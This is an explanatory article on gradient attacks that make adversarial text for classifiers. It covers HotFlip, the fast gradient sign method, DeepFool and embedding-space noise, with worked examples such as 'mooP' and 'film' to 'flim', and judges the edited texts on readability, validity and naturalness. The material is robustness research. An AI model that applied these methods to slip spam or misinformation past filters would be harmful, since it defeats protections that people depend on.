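# Readability and human-judged quality of adversarial text examples made by gradient attacks

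## What makes an adversarial text example good or bad?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has edited so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output, while the correct answer for a human reader should stay the same. Researchers were already studying attacks on simple linear spam filters in 2004 and 2005. In the early 2010s they found that neural networks for image classification could be fooled too, and around 2017 they turned to neural networks that read text. A gradient attack creates adversarial examples by using the model's derivatives to choose the edits. People cannot tell the edited images from the originals, but edited sentences often look odd or change their meaning, so a text that fools the model may still be a poor adversarial example.

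### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. It is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that computes a probability for each label. The loss $J(x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ whose correct label is $y$. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to $y$, so it is close to zero when that probability is near one and large when it is near zero.

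A gradient attack changes the input to raise the loss and keeps the parameters fixed, whereas training changes the parameters to lower the loss. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(x, y)$, which holds one derivative for each number in the input. Each derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes these derivatives in one backward pass through the network.

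*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) shows how much changing one character can alter a classifier's output. The classifier sorted news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. It gave a 57% probability to World, the correct label, for an item about the Soweto township marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". After the attack changed "mood" to "mooP", the classifier gave 95% to Science/Technology. That left at most 5% for World, so the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0.

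Computing such a gradient requires the model's parameters. Attacks with this access are called white-box attacks. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs, which may be a probability for every label or just the winning label. Black-box attackers can still use gradients from a substitute model. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes attackers who query the target repeatedly, train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute. This works only if examples made against one model also fool another, a property called transferability.

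### Characters and words as vectors

A neural network works on numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. The simplest encoding is the one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place of the chosen character and 0 everywhere else. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the letter "c", which becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, ..., 0). The character-level classifier attacked in that paper comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). The classifier's alphabet has 70 characters (26 letters, 10 digits, 33 other signs and the new line). It takes in up to 1,014 characters of a text, and blanks and anything else outside the alphabet become vectors of zeros. The input is therefore a grid of 70,980 numbers, nearly all of them 0. The gradient has the same number of entries, including derivatives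 at each position for the characters that are not there. An attacker can use these to estimate the effect of a substitution before trying it.

Words can also have one-hot vectors, with a vocabulary in place of the alphabet. These vectors are very long, since a vocabulary of whole words can have half a million entries, and most word-level models immediately convert them into embeddings. An embedding is a shorter vector of real numbers that represents a character, word or token. If the matrix $E$ has one column for each word, multiplying it by a word's one-hot vector $x$ gives that word's embedding, $e = Ex$. The word-level model that Liang and colleagues attacked used embeddings of 300 numbers, pretrained on a large body of text. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* that such training relies on the assumption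 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. This is only roughly true, since "good" and "bad" have opposite meanings but fit into the same places in a sentence, so their embeddings can lie close together.

A character-level model takes single characters as its input units, and a word-level model takes whole words. The difference matters most for strings outside the word-level model's vocabulary. A word-level model gives all of them the same placeholder, usually written UNK, whether the string is "mooP" or a rare surname. A character-level model computes a representation for any string from its characters. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to the new string's representation were "moral", "Moral", "coral" and "morals", and "local" was not among the top five. They argue that this makes character-level models more likely to make errors under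 small edits.

An attacker can make a character edit (changing single letters) or a word edit (replacing a whole word) against either a character-level or a word-level model. A misspelling works against a word-level model, but usually crudely, by turning an informative word into UNK, the token for words outside the model's vocabulary.

Most current language models fall between the two kinds. They use subword tokens, in which a common word is one unit and a rarer word splits into pieces. For example, "cryptocurrency" becomes "crypt", "ocur" and "rency" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls byte-pair encoding, one method of making these pieces, the de facto standard for large language models. A subword model does not receive spelling directly, so a changed letter reaches it as a different token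 or series of tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) aims to remove this limitation by converting a finished model to single bytes.

### Why a small edit shows in text

The best-known adversarial image is a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input value by the same tiny amount in the direction that raises the loss. The shift equalled the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, about 1/255 of the range from dark to light. Nobody notices a change of that size in a pixel, but it affects the classifier because an image has so many input values, about 150,000 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the worst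 direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even if $\epsilon$ stays too small to see.

Text has no equivalent of the faint pixel shifts used to attack images. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one character, and a reader can usually see it. In the one-hot encoding, replacing a character changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, and the vectors in between don't represent any character. Embeddings are continuous, but only a limited number of points in their space correspond to real words, so a slightly shifted embedding generally doesn't correspond to any text. The exceptions are edits that exploit the character encoding, such as substituting look-alike letters from other alphabets or inserting invisible control characters. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) reviews these methods.

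Distance is also less informative for text than for images. A small numerical distance between two images nearly always means that they look the same. Any two different words, represented as one-hot vectors, are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "bad" or "carburettor". Counting the changed words has the same weakness, since deleting a single "not" can reverse a review. Zhang and colleagues also mention in their survey that a spelling or grammar check may catch or correct visible edits before the text reaches the classifier.

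### Four criteria for a good example

Liang and colleagues wanted an adversarial text to cause a wrong output without the edit drawing a reader's attention. They also wanted people to still be able to classify the text correctly without much effort. They had in mind a spam message, which has to get past the filter and still advertise something.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, turned demands of this sort into four criteria. A good adversarial text

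- fools the target classifier;
- resembles the original;
- reads fluently or naturally;
- keeps its original label.

For images, people usually check only whether the example fools the classifier and resembles the original. These checks are enough because a picture of a panda with invisible noise added is still clear and still shows a panda. A text that closely resembles the original can still be unclear or mean something different. Ebrahimi and colleagues use the sentence "this was a good movie". Replacing "good" with "bad" keeps four of the five words and leaves the sentence fluent. The classifier's output changes from positive to negative, and a program that compares the new output with the stored label records a successful attack. But the edit has made the review negative, so the classifier's new answer is correct.

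If an edit changes a text's correct label, a model that changes its prediction to match has not been fooled. The attack seems to succeed only because the scoring still uses the old label. Xu and colleagues therefore consider attacks on text trivial unless the label has to stay the same. Otherwise, an attacker could swap "amazing" for "awful", or change a number in a passage when the question asks for the year of an event. A less obvious example is replacing "good" with "tolerable", which may flip the sentiment even though the sentence still looks much the same. They use automatic scores for fooling, resemblance and fluency, but hold that only people can decide whether a text has kept its label. An evaluation without human judges therefore has no direct check for a changed label, which is the fault in the "bad movie" sentence.

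They also complain that most earlier work largely ignored fluency and label preservation, and they include *HotFlip* in that criticism. This seems a little harsh. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label their character edits, and they restricted their word edits because of the "good movie" problem. One edit that survived those restrictions comes close to meeting all four criteria. A reviewer wrote that "enigma" is a good name for a film "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and the attack changed "good" to "terrific". The review is still as scornful, perhaps more so, but the classifier misclassified it.

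### Readability, validity and naturalness

People can judge an altered text on its readability, validity and naturalness, and a text that does well on one may do badly on another. Readability is how easily a person can make out what the text says. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) defines the other two in a way that suits classification well. A text is valid if people give it the same label as the original, and natural if they think a person wrote it.

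The "mooP" headline is readable and valid because the word is easy to recognize and the item is still world news. It is not very natural, because few people type a capital there. "This was a bad movie" is readable and natural but invalid as an edit of the positive review. A text can also be natural and valid but take some effort to read, like "ths ws a gd mvie", which could easily be a text message from someone in a hurry.

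Text can also be unnatural without spelling mistakes. Dyrmishi and colleagues discuss an altered fake-news item that contains the name "Donald Hobo". The words are easy to read, but no such person exists, and the researchers argue that the item loses its effect as fake news once readers become suspicious.

The validity of an adversarial example depends on the task. Changing "good" to "bad" in a sentence about a film makes the example invalid for a sentiment classifier but not for a topic classifier, since the sentence is still about a film. Measuring validity also requires a baseline, because people sometimes disagree with the official label of an unaltered text. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore compare the answers people give for altered texts with those given for the originals.

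Papers use the terms naturalness, fluency and readability loosely. Xu and colleagues asked their judges "How natural does the text read?" and then called the result fluency in one sentence and readability in the next. A text could score poorly on that question because people cannot decipher it, or because they understand it at once but find it strange.

### The models under attack

Most of the early experiments attacked three families of models. Convolutional networks slide small filters along the text to detect local patterns. Recurrent networks, most commonly LSTMs, process the text in order and carry a summary forward. BERT and its relatives are Transformers, which relate every token to every other token, and they learn from large amounts of unlabelled text before being trained on a particular task. Liang and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks. The main target in *HotFlip*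 combined convolutions over characters with an LSTM. Xu and colleagues built their examples against one convolutional and two LSTM classifiers, then tried the best examples on BERT. Dyrmishi and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still attacks a word-level convolutional network, a word-level LSTM and BERT.

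In 2026, people build text classifiers mainly by fine-tuning encoders descended from BERT, such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, or by fine-tuning or prompting a large language model. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the predictors from 24 recent papers with a prompted model. It matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets, but fine-tuning was still the most accurate option overall. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) found that BERT-type encoders had costs and delays ten to a hundred times lower than prompted language models, with similar and often better accuracy.

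## Why does gradient noise turn text into gibberish, and does rounding to real words help?

The fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda labelled as a gibbon, is the simplest gradient attack. It rests on a linear approximation. If an attacker adds a small vector $\eta$ to the input $x$, the loss rises by about $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J(x, y)$. Suppose that no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in either direction. The loss then rises most if every entry has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its derivative, so the altered input is

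$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

The added vector is not random, although it looks like static on an image and researchers often call it noise. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) explain in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that random noise is much weaker because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient.

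For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked images of handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all 0 or 1, using an $\epsilon$ of 0.25. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, although people can still read them. The digits are a useful comparison because one-hot vectors also consist of 0s and 1s. A screen can display a pixel with the value 0.25 as dark grey, but it can't directly display a one-hot vector with noise added, so a program has to decide which character to print.

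### Stray letters in a motorcycle description

Liang and colleagues applied the method directly to the one-hot vectors of their character-level classifier. The classifier had correctly labeled an encyclopedia entry beginning "The Suzuki DR-Z400 is a dual purpose motorcycle" as Means of Transportation. After the attack, it labeled the entry Company, and the text began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposecmotorcycle". Liang and colleagues call the result unreadable, which is a little strong because every original letter is still there in the right order. The attack removed the word boundaries by replacing all 12 spaces with letters, and it added six more letters at the front.

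The encoding suggests an explanation, which is an inference from the published string but fits well. The attack adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ at every entry of a letter's one-hot vector, so the letter's own entry becomes $1 - \epsilon$ or $1 + \epsilon$, and every other entry is at most $\epsilon$. If the program prints the character with the largest entry, the letter can change only when $\epsilon > 1 - \epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ must exceed 0.5, about 70 times the value used for the panda.

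Spaces are easier to corrupt than letters because Zhang and colleagues encode a space as all zeros, leaving no 1 for the noise to overcome. Even the faintest noise makes some entries positive, and the program prints a character where there was a space. The sign method gives all the positive entries the same value, so dozens of characters usually tie for the largest. Programs that search a list for its largest entry generally return the first one in a tie, and this classifier's alphabet starts with a, b, c. If each derivative were independently and equally likely to be positive or negative, a space would become "a" half of the time, "b" a quarter of the time, "c" an eighth of the time, and so on. For 18 stray letters, this predicts nine a's and hardly anything after "g". The published string has ten a's, and no stray letter comes after "g". An even choice among the tied characters should also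 have produced digits, punctuation and letters from the end of the alphabet.

The six letters at the front also fit, though not perfectly. The classifier reads 1,014 characters in reverse order, so the unused places of a short text come before its first word when the text is reversed again. If those places hold zeros, the noise should turn them into letters too, but this entry has more than 900 unused places and only six letters in front. Liang and colleagues may have trimmed the string for print, or most of the derivatives that far from the text may have been exactly zero. The string was probably tidied somewhat, because it contains capital letters and the classifier's standard alphabet does not.

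Making $\epsilon$ larger would not help. A letter keeps the largest entry at any $\epsilon$ if its own derivative is positive, and loses it once $\epsilon$ passes 0.5 if that derivative is negative. Roughly half the letters would therefore change together, most of them to "a" or "b". The attacker can't choose an $\epsilon$ that alters just two or three well-placed letters, because taking the sign discards the sizes of the derivatives, which indicate where a change matters most.

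Liang and colleagues also tried changing only the characters with the largest derivatives, which turned part of the entry into "afdual purboce matorcyclebmaaufacturea". This changed seven of the entry's 86 characters, and the replacements again come from the start of the alphabet. A patient reader can work out the meaning, but the damage is obvious, and Liang and colleagues rejected this version as unnatural. From then on they used gradients to find the phrases worth editing and chose the edits by other means.

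### Adding the noise to word embeddings

Embeddings look like a better place for noise because their entries are real numbers, which can change by any amount. Miyato and colleagues used them in this way in 2016, though they wanted to improve a classifier's training rather than to attack it. They joined the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$, computed the gradient $g = \nabla_s J$ and added

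$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the length of the whole step, and words with larger derivatives move further. Training an LSTM to classify these noisy inputs reduced its error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%. The training did not require turning the noisy vectors back into text, and Miyato and colleagues did not present their method as a defence against attackers.

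Their noise was also far too weak to change a word. They scaled the embeddings so that each of the 256 entries had a standard deviation of 1, which makes a typical embedding about 16 units long. A step of length 5, which worked well for them, is about 0.3 units per word if spread evenly over an average review of 239 words. The classifier responds to the combined effect of hundreds of these shifts, but each word's vector barely moves.

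In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) wanted texts that a person could read. They added noise to the embeddings and then replaced each noisy vector with the nearest embedding of a real word. This rounding guarantees that the output contains only vocabulary words, however strong the noise is. They tried three ways of computing the noise.

When applied to embeddings, the gradient sign method moves every word by the same distance, $\epsilon\sqrt{D}$ for embeddings with $D$ entries. With 300 entries and an $\epsilon$ of 0.25, that distance is 4.3, and "the" moves as far as "terrible". The gradient value method steps along the gradient itself, as Miyato and colleagues did, so the words that most affect the loss move furthest and the others hardly move.

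The third is DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers that searches for the shortest step that changes the output. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a linear classifier that chooses one label when $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ is positive and the other when it is negative. The shortest route to the boundary between the labels is

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool uses the gradient in place of $w$ and repeats the step, recomputing the gradient at each new point, until the label changes. With more than two labels, it steps toward the boundary that appears closest. The steps can end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the sum of the steps by 1.02 to cross it. On one large image classifier, DeepFool's noise averaged 0.19% of the length of the image vector, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method.

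### Why rounding often removes the noise

For images, a shorter step is better because it is harder to see. For text that will be rounded, a step can easily be too short. Let $e$ be the embedding of the original word, $v$ the embedding of another word and $r$ the noise. The noisy vector $e + r$ is closer to $v$ than to $e$ only if

$$r \cdot \frac{v - e}{\|v - e\|} > \frac{\|v - e\|}{2}.$$

The left side is the distance the noise covers in the direction of $v$, and the right side is half the distance between the two words. If the noise does not pass the midpoint on the way to any other word, rounding restores the original word.

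In a toy example with two-dimensional embeddings, a favourable review contains the word "good" at (0, 0), and the only other words in the vocabulary are "decent" at (2, 0), "bad" at (0, 3) and "carburettor" at (4, 4). The gradient of the loss at "good" is (0.3, 0.9), so the loss rises three times as fast along the second axis as along the first.

| Noise | Noisy vector | Nearest word |
|---|---|---|
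| Gradient sign, $\epsilon$ = 0.8 | (0.8, 0.8) | good |
| Gradient sign, $\epsilon$ = 1.2 | (1.2, 1.2) | decent |
| Gradient sign, $\epsilon$ = 2.5 | (2.5, 2.5) | carburettor |
| Gradient value, step of length 2 | (0.63, 1.90) | bad |

At 0.8, the noise might fool the classifier, but the text rounds back to the original. At 1.2, the noise has passed the midpoint to "decent", so the word rounds to "decent" and the review still makes sense. At 2.5, the word rounds to the name of a car part, which doesn't fit in a film review. The gradient value method follows the gradient more closely and chooses "bad", which makes the review unfavourable. The same problem can arise with other favourable reviews, because the loss rises as the review becomes less favourable, so the gradient often points towards words that change the correct label.

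Choosing the nearest word doesn't prevent such reversals in real embeddings either. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) found in *TextBugger* that "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst" in word2vec, a widely used set of pretrained embeddings. They switched to GloVe and considered the five nearest words, which they say guarantees a similar meaning. That claim seems too strong, since GloVe also learns from the words that occur near each other.

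Rounding hurts DeepFool most. DeepFool stops just beyond the classifier's boundary, which is unrelated to the midpoints between words. An overshoot of 2% rarely moves a vector far enough that it rounds to a new word, so Gong and colleagues had to use a much larger one. The larger overshoot gives up the short step that made DeepFool attractive.

Gradient noise works because many tiny shifts add up, and rounding also undermines this. It erases shifts that don't pass the midpoint between the original word and another, and enlarges the rest into whole-word replacements. A replacement may also move the vector in directions other than the gradient's. The linear approximation is least reliable over such long distances, so the loss may even fall.

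### Accuracy before and after rounding

Gong and colleagues tested gradient sign noise on a classifier of IMDB reviews that was right 87.87% of the time on unaltered texts. At a noise scale of 0.25, its accuracy fell to 12.13% when it received the noisy embeddings directly, but rounding them to real words raised it to 67.70%. At a scale of 0.40, accuracy after rounding was only 13.34%.

Gong and colleagues withdrew the paper containing these figures two days after posting it, commenting that it "lacks some crucial details" and that they would resubmit a full version. The pattern is what we would expect from the geometry, but the exact values deserve less trust than those in a finished paper.

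The accuracy before rounding is exactly 100% minus the accuracy on unaltered texts. Apparently the noise reversed every prediction, including the wrong ones, which became right. This would happen if the attack pushed each review away from the classifier's own answer instead of the correct label. It would also mean that the attack could not lower accuracy below about 12%. If the rounded texts reversed right and wrong predictions equally often, the attack still worked after rounding on about 27% of the reviews at a scale of 0.25 and on about 98% at 0.40.

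Gradient sign noise could plausibly cause such a jump after a moderate increase in scale, because it moves every word by the same distance. Many words can therefore pass the midpoint to a neighbouring word within a narrow range of scales. In most reviews the attacker needs only one or two of these replacements, but the noise produces all of them.

The published samples vary in quality. In the good ones, replacing a single word changes the label of the whole text, and Gong and colleagues report many such cases. In a poor one, a newswire item from their Reuters-2 dataset, the attack replaced 19.7% of the words, or about one in five. The replacements are all correctly spelled, so a spelling checker would not flag them, but a sentence with that many substitutions is unlikely to stay grammatical, let alone keep its meaning.

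Gong and colleagues describe their texts as very high in quality, based on Word Mover's Distance, an automatic score that uses the distances between word embeddings. However, the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) judges their examples less readable than those of a rival method, and *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) calls the output of this approach word salad. The 2021 paper attributes the problem to replacing every word with a neighbour. Rounding leaves words with too little noise unchanged, so this explanation is not quite right, but it becomes more accurate as the noise gets stronger.

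### Restricting the noise to directions that lead to real words

The rival method in the survey comes from *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018). Like Miyato and colleagues, the researchers wanted noise for training, but they also wanted people to be able to understand it. Unrestricted noise usually points to a place in the embedding space where there is no word. When they looked for the word closest to its direction, the results made little sense. For example, a learner of English had written "practise" where "play" was correct, and the noise on "practise" pointed most nearly towards "UNFORTUNETELY".

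Their remedy is to build the noise only from directions that lead to other words. For a word with embedding $e$ and another word with embedding $w_k$, the direction is

$$d_k = \frac{w_k - e}{\|w_k - e\|_2},$$

and the noise is a weighted sum, $r = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$. The attack sets the weights by taking the gradient of the loss with respect to $\alpha$ and scaling it to a fixed length. By the chain rule, each weight is proportional to $\nabla_e J \cdot d_k$, the rate at which the loss rises as the vector starts to move towards word $k$. Comparing a word with the entire vocabulary would be slow, so the method considers only its nearest neighbours, for example the ten closest words.

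In the toy example, the rates are 0.3 for "decent", 0.9 for "bad" and 0.85 for "carburettor". The unrelated word "carburettor" has almost as high a rate as "bad" because the rate depends only on a word's direction, not its distance. Limiting the choice to near neighbours was mainly meant to save computation, but it also excludes many unrelated words. It doesn't exclude "bad", which is close and has the highest rate.

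To produce a text, Sato and colleagues find the word with the strongest noise and replace it with the word that the noise points to. In one excellent example, changing "this" to "that" in a negative review's phrase "this sorry movie" turned the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. Few readers would notice the edit, and none would think that the reviewer liked the film. A clumsier edit changed "The essence of this film" to "The essence from THIS film". In a favourable review, the noise on "better" pointed to "worse", a replacement that Sato and colleagues say might change the correct label. For "practise", the restricted noise pointed to "play", the correct word. These are selected examples, and the paper gives no success rate for the rewritten texts.

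The restriction did not harm the training. The error rate on IMDB was 6.08%, against 6.12% with unrestricted noise. This surprised Sato and colleagues, who had expected the added clarity to reduce accuracy somewhat.

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, objected that this noise still mixes many directions at once. A weight can also be negative, which moves the vector away from a word. Their method starts from the unrestricted noise on each word, finds the neighbour whose direction matches it best, and keeps only the part of the noise that points to that neighbour. It then keeps the noise on the quarter of words where it is strongest and sets the rest to zero.

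Barham and Feizi compared the methods by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The original IMDB reviews had an average perplexity of 117.93. Unrestricted noise raised it to 122.53, and the method of Sato and colleagues raised it to 123.86, so pointing the noise at real words did not by itself produce more ordinary text. Barham and Feizi suggest this is because Sato's method spreads its weights over many directions and uses much stronger noise. Their own method raised perplexity only to 119.02, but part of that advantage must come from leaving three quarters of the words unchanged. The remaining quarter is still about 60 words in an average review, a larger share than in the poor Reuters sample, and readers would surely notice if all of them were replaced.

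Barham and Feizi note that with the best settings for all three methods, the noisy vectors generally remain closer to the original word than to any other. Rounding to the nearest word, as Gong and colleagues do, would restore the original review. The altered texts that Barham and Feizi print instead show the word each vector moved towards, so the reader sees a complete replacement where the classifier received only a small step towards the new word. The printed text may therefore fail to fool the classifier, and its correct label may differ from the original's. Barham and Feizi say that clear label changes are rare in their output, but this is their impression from reading the examples, and they did not test it with human judges.

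An attacker who needs a finished text has to replace whole words anyway, and can use the gradient to score each candidate word directly instead of first making a noisy vector. *HotFlip* takes this approach.

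## How does a gradient pick a single character or word to change?

HotFlip treats the replacement of a character as a step from one one-hot vector to another. If a text has the character $a$ at some position, the step that replaces it with $b$ is a vector $v$ with −1 in the place of $a$, +1 in the place of $b$ and zeros everywhere else. By the same linear approximation as in the fast gradient sign method, the loss rises by about $v \cdot \nabla_x J$, and the zeros remove all but two of the derivatives:

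$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

The estimated gain from replacing a character is the gradient's entry for the new character minus its entry for the old one. One forward pass and one backward pass give every derivative, so Ebrahimi and colleagues can estimate the effect of every possible replacement and choose the one with the largest estimated gain. Testing every single-character replacement directly would take 13,800 forward passes for a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

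A HotFlip step moves the input much farther than gradient sign noise does, but it always ends on a real character. It also uses the sizes of the derivatives, not just their signs.

### Checking the formula on "film" and "flim"

Liang and colleagues published the derivatives for one small edit, so we can check the formula by hand. They changed "film" to "flim" in an encyclopedia entry about the comedy *Maisie*. They wanted the classifier to label the entry Company instead of its true class, Film. The edit replaces "i" with "l" in the second position and "l" with "i" in the third. The formula subtracts the derivative of each letter removed and adds the derivative of each letter inserted.

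| Change | Loss for Film | Loss for Company |
|---|---|---|
| Second place: "i" out | +0.01913 | −4.61543 |
| Second place: "l" in | +0.00707 | −1.71717 |
| Third place: "l" out | +0.03177 | −7.62243 |
| Third place: "i" in | +0.01457 | −3.50519 |
| Estimated total | +0.07254 | −17.46022 |

The loss for the true class should rise by about 0.07 and the loss for the target class should fall by about 17.5, both of which the attacker wants. The edit worked. The classifier's prediction changed from 99.6% Film to 99.0% Company, even though the entry still ends with the title "Maisie (film)".

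However, the estimated sizes are badly wrong. Film's probability fell from 99.6% to at most 1%, so its loss rose from 0.004 to at least 4.6, more than sixty times the estimated increase. Company's starting probability is not given, but it can be inferred from the derivatives. In every row, Company's derivative is about 240 times as large as Film's and has the opposite sign. When two labels share nearly all the probability, this ratio is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class. A ratio of 240 gives a $p$ of 99.6%, which matches Film's starting probability, so Company must have held almost all of the remaining 0.4%. Its loss therefore fell from about 5.5 to 0.01, a third of the estimated fall.

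The estimate is wrong because it extends the slope at the starting point over the whole edit. The loss for Film is almost flat while the classifier's confidence is 99.6%, and becomes steep only once that confidence starts to drop. HotFlip uses the estimate only to rank the possible edits, which is much easier than predicting the new loss.

### Insertions, deletions and longer series of edits

HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each operation as a chain of replacements. The classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked stores each word in a row of fixed length, with padding after the last letter. Inserting an exclamation mark into "past" to make "pas!t" replaces the "t" with "!" and the first padding symbol with "t". Deleting the "o" from "actor" replaces the "o" with "r" and the original "r" with padding. The estimated gain is the sum of the gains for these replacements.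 The chain stops at the end of the word, so the rest of the text stays where it is.

Inserting or deleting a character near the start of a long word causes many replacements, so the sum can become large just from the number of terms. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore divide the sum by $\sqrt{2N}$, the length of a step with $N$ replacements. The result estimates the increase per unit of distance rather than the total increase. This seems sensible because the linear approximation is less reliable over long steps. In practice, the attack chose a replacement about 80% of the time, and it deleted characters twice as often as it inserted them.

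One edit is often not enough. A greedy search makes the best edit, computes a new gradient for the altered text, makes the next best edit, and so on. HotFlip's beam search instead keeps several partly edited texts, ten in the main experiment. At each round it computes a gradient for every text in the beam, considers the possible next edits and keeps the ten best results. The score for a series of three edits is

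$$\sum_{k=1}^{3} \frac{\partial J(x_{k-1})}{\partial c_k}.$$

Here $c_k$ is the $k$-th edit and $x_{k-1}$ is the text just before it, so $x_0$ is the original. Each derivative is computed on the text as edited so far, so the search can partly account for how the edits interact.

A gradient-guided beam search with width $b$ and at most $r$ edits takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing the exact loss for every possible edit would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of size $|V|$. For 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and 20 edits, the gradient-guided search takes about 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while the exact search takes about 2.8 million forward passes.

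Beam search is also useful without gradients. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a word-level attack that uses it to avoid unnecessary replacements that a greedy search can make. The attack uses LIME to choose which words to change. LIME estimates each word's importance from the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text.

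### How well character edits work

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on all 7,600 test items in AG's News, the dataset behind the "mooP" headline. Its success rate against the undefended classifier was 98.16%. This run used only replacements and counted any wrong label as a success, however low the classifier's confidence was.

A separate run on a tenth of the test set also allowed insertions and deletions, with a limit of 10% of the characters. The attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to produce a wrong label with at least 0.5 confidence. That is about eight characters in a 200-character item, so the headline with its single capital P has far fewer edits than average. If each edit falls in a different word, roughly a quarter of the words will contain a typing error.

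When Ebrahimi and colleagues required a confidence of 0.9, beam search still succeeded on more than 90% of items. Greedy search did noticeably worse at high confidence. A black-box attack that tried random character changes was weaker still, which is good evidence that the gradient finds characters that affect the model's prediction.

HotFlip accepts a character edit only if the new string is not in the vocabulary. Without this rule, changing one letter could turn "now" into "not", or "talk" into "tale", and the reader would have no sign that anything was wrong. A string such as "taln" looks like a mistake, and the reader can usually work out the intended word. The rule protects the meaning by making every edit a visible misspelling, but this also makes the text somewhat less natural.

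Whether an edited string counts as a word depends on the vocabulary used. Ebrahimi and colleagues show an edit that turns "ships" into "hips", which is an English word. They also list the words whose representations are closest to that of the new string, and "hips" isn't among them, so their vocabulary probably lacked it.

### Why word edits are harder

HotFlip works in the same way on a word-level model, with the vocabulary in place of the alphabet. When the model multiplies a one-hot vector by an embedding matrix, the chain rule turns the estimate into

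$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e J,$$

where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the old and new words. In the toy example with the gradient (0.3, 0.9), replacing "good" has an estimated gain of 0.6 for "decent", 2.7 for "bad" and 4.8 for "carburettor". HotFlip would therefore choose the car part. The method of Sato and colleagues divides by the distance to each word, which put "bad" slightly ahead. HotFlip doesn't, so distant words can get very high estimates even though the linear approximation is least reliable for them.

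Ebrahimi and colleagues excluded such words with three constraints when they attacked a convolutional classifier of film reviews:

- The cosine similarity of the two embeddings has to exceed 0.8.
- The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one.
- The attack may not replace very common function words such as "the", or swap a word for another form of itself.

Only 41 successful examples remained, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labeled correctly, each with one or two replacements. Some read well, like the change from "intermittently pleasing" to "intermittently satisfying", but others don't. Where a reviewer wrote that an actor "exudes none of the charm", the attack changed "exudes" to "infuses", which is the right part of speech but doesn't fit the sentence.

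The constraints that preserve meaning also weaken the attack. The estimated gain can't exceed the distance between the old and new words' embeddings multiplied by the length of the gradient. If the embeddings have equal length, a cosine similarity above 0.8 keeps that distance below 0.63 times their length, compared with 1.41 times for embeddings at right angles. A near-synonym therefore tends to affect the classifier in much the same way as the original word. Misspellings avoid this trade-off because the reader mentally restores the original word, while to a character-level model the new string may resemble a quite different one.

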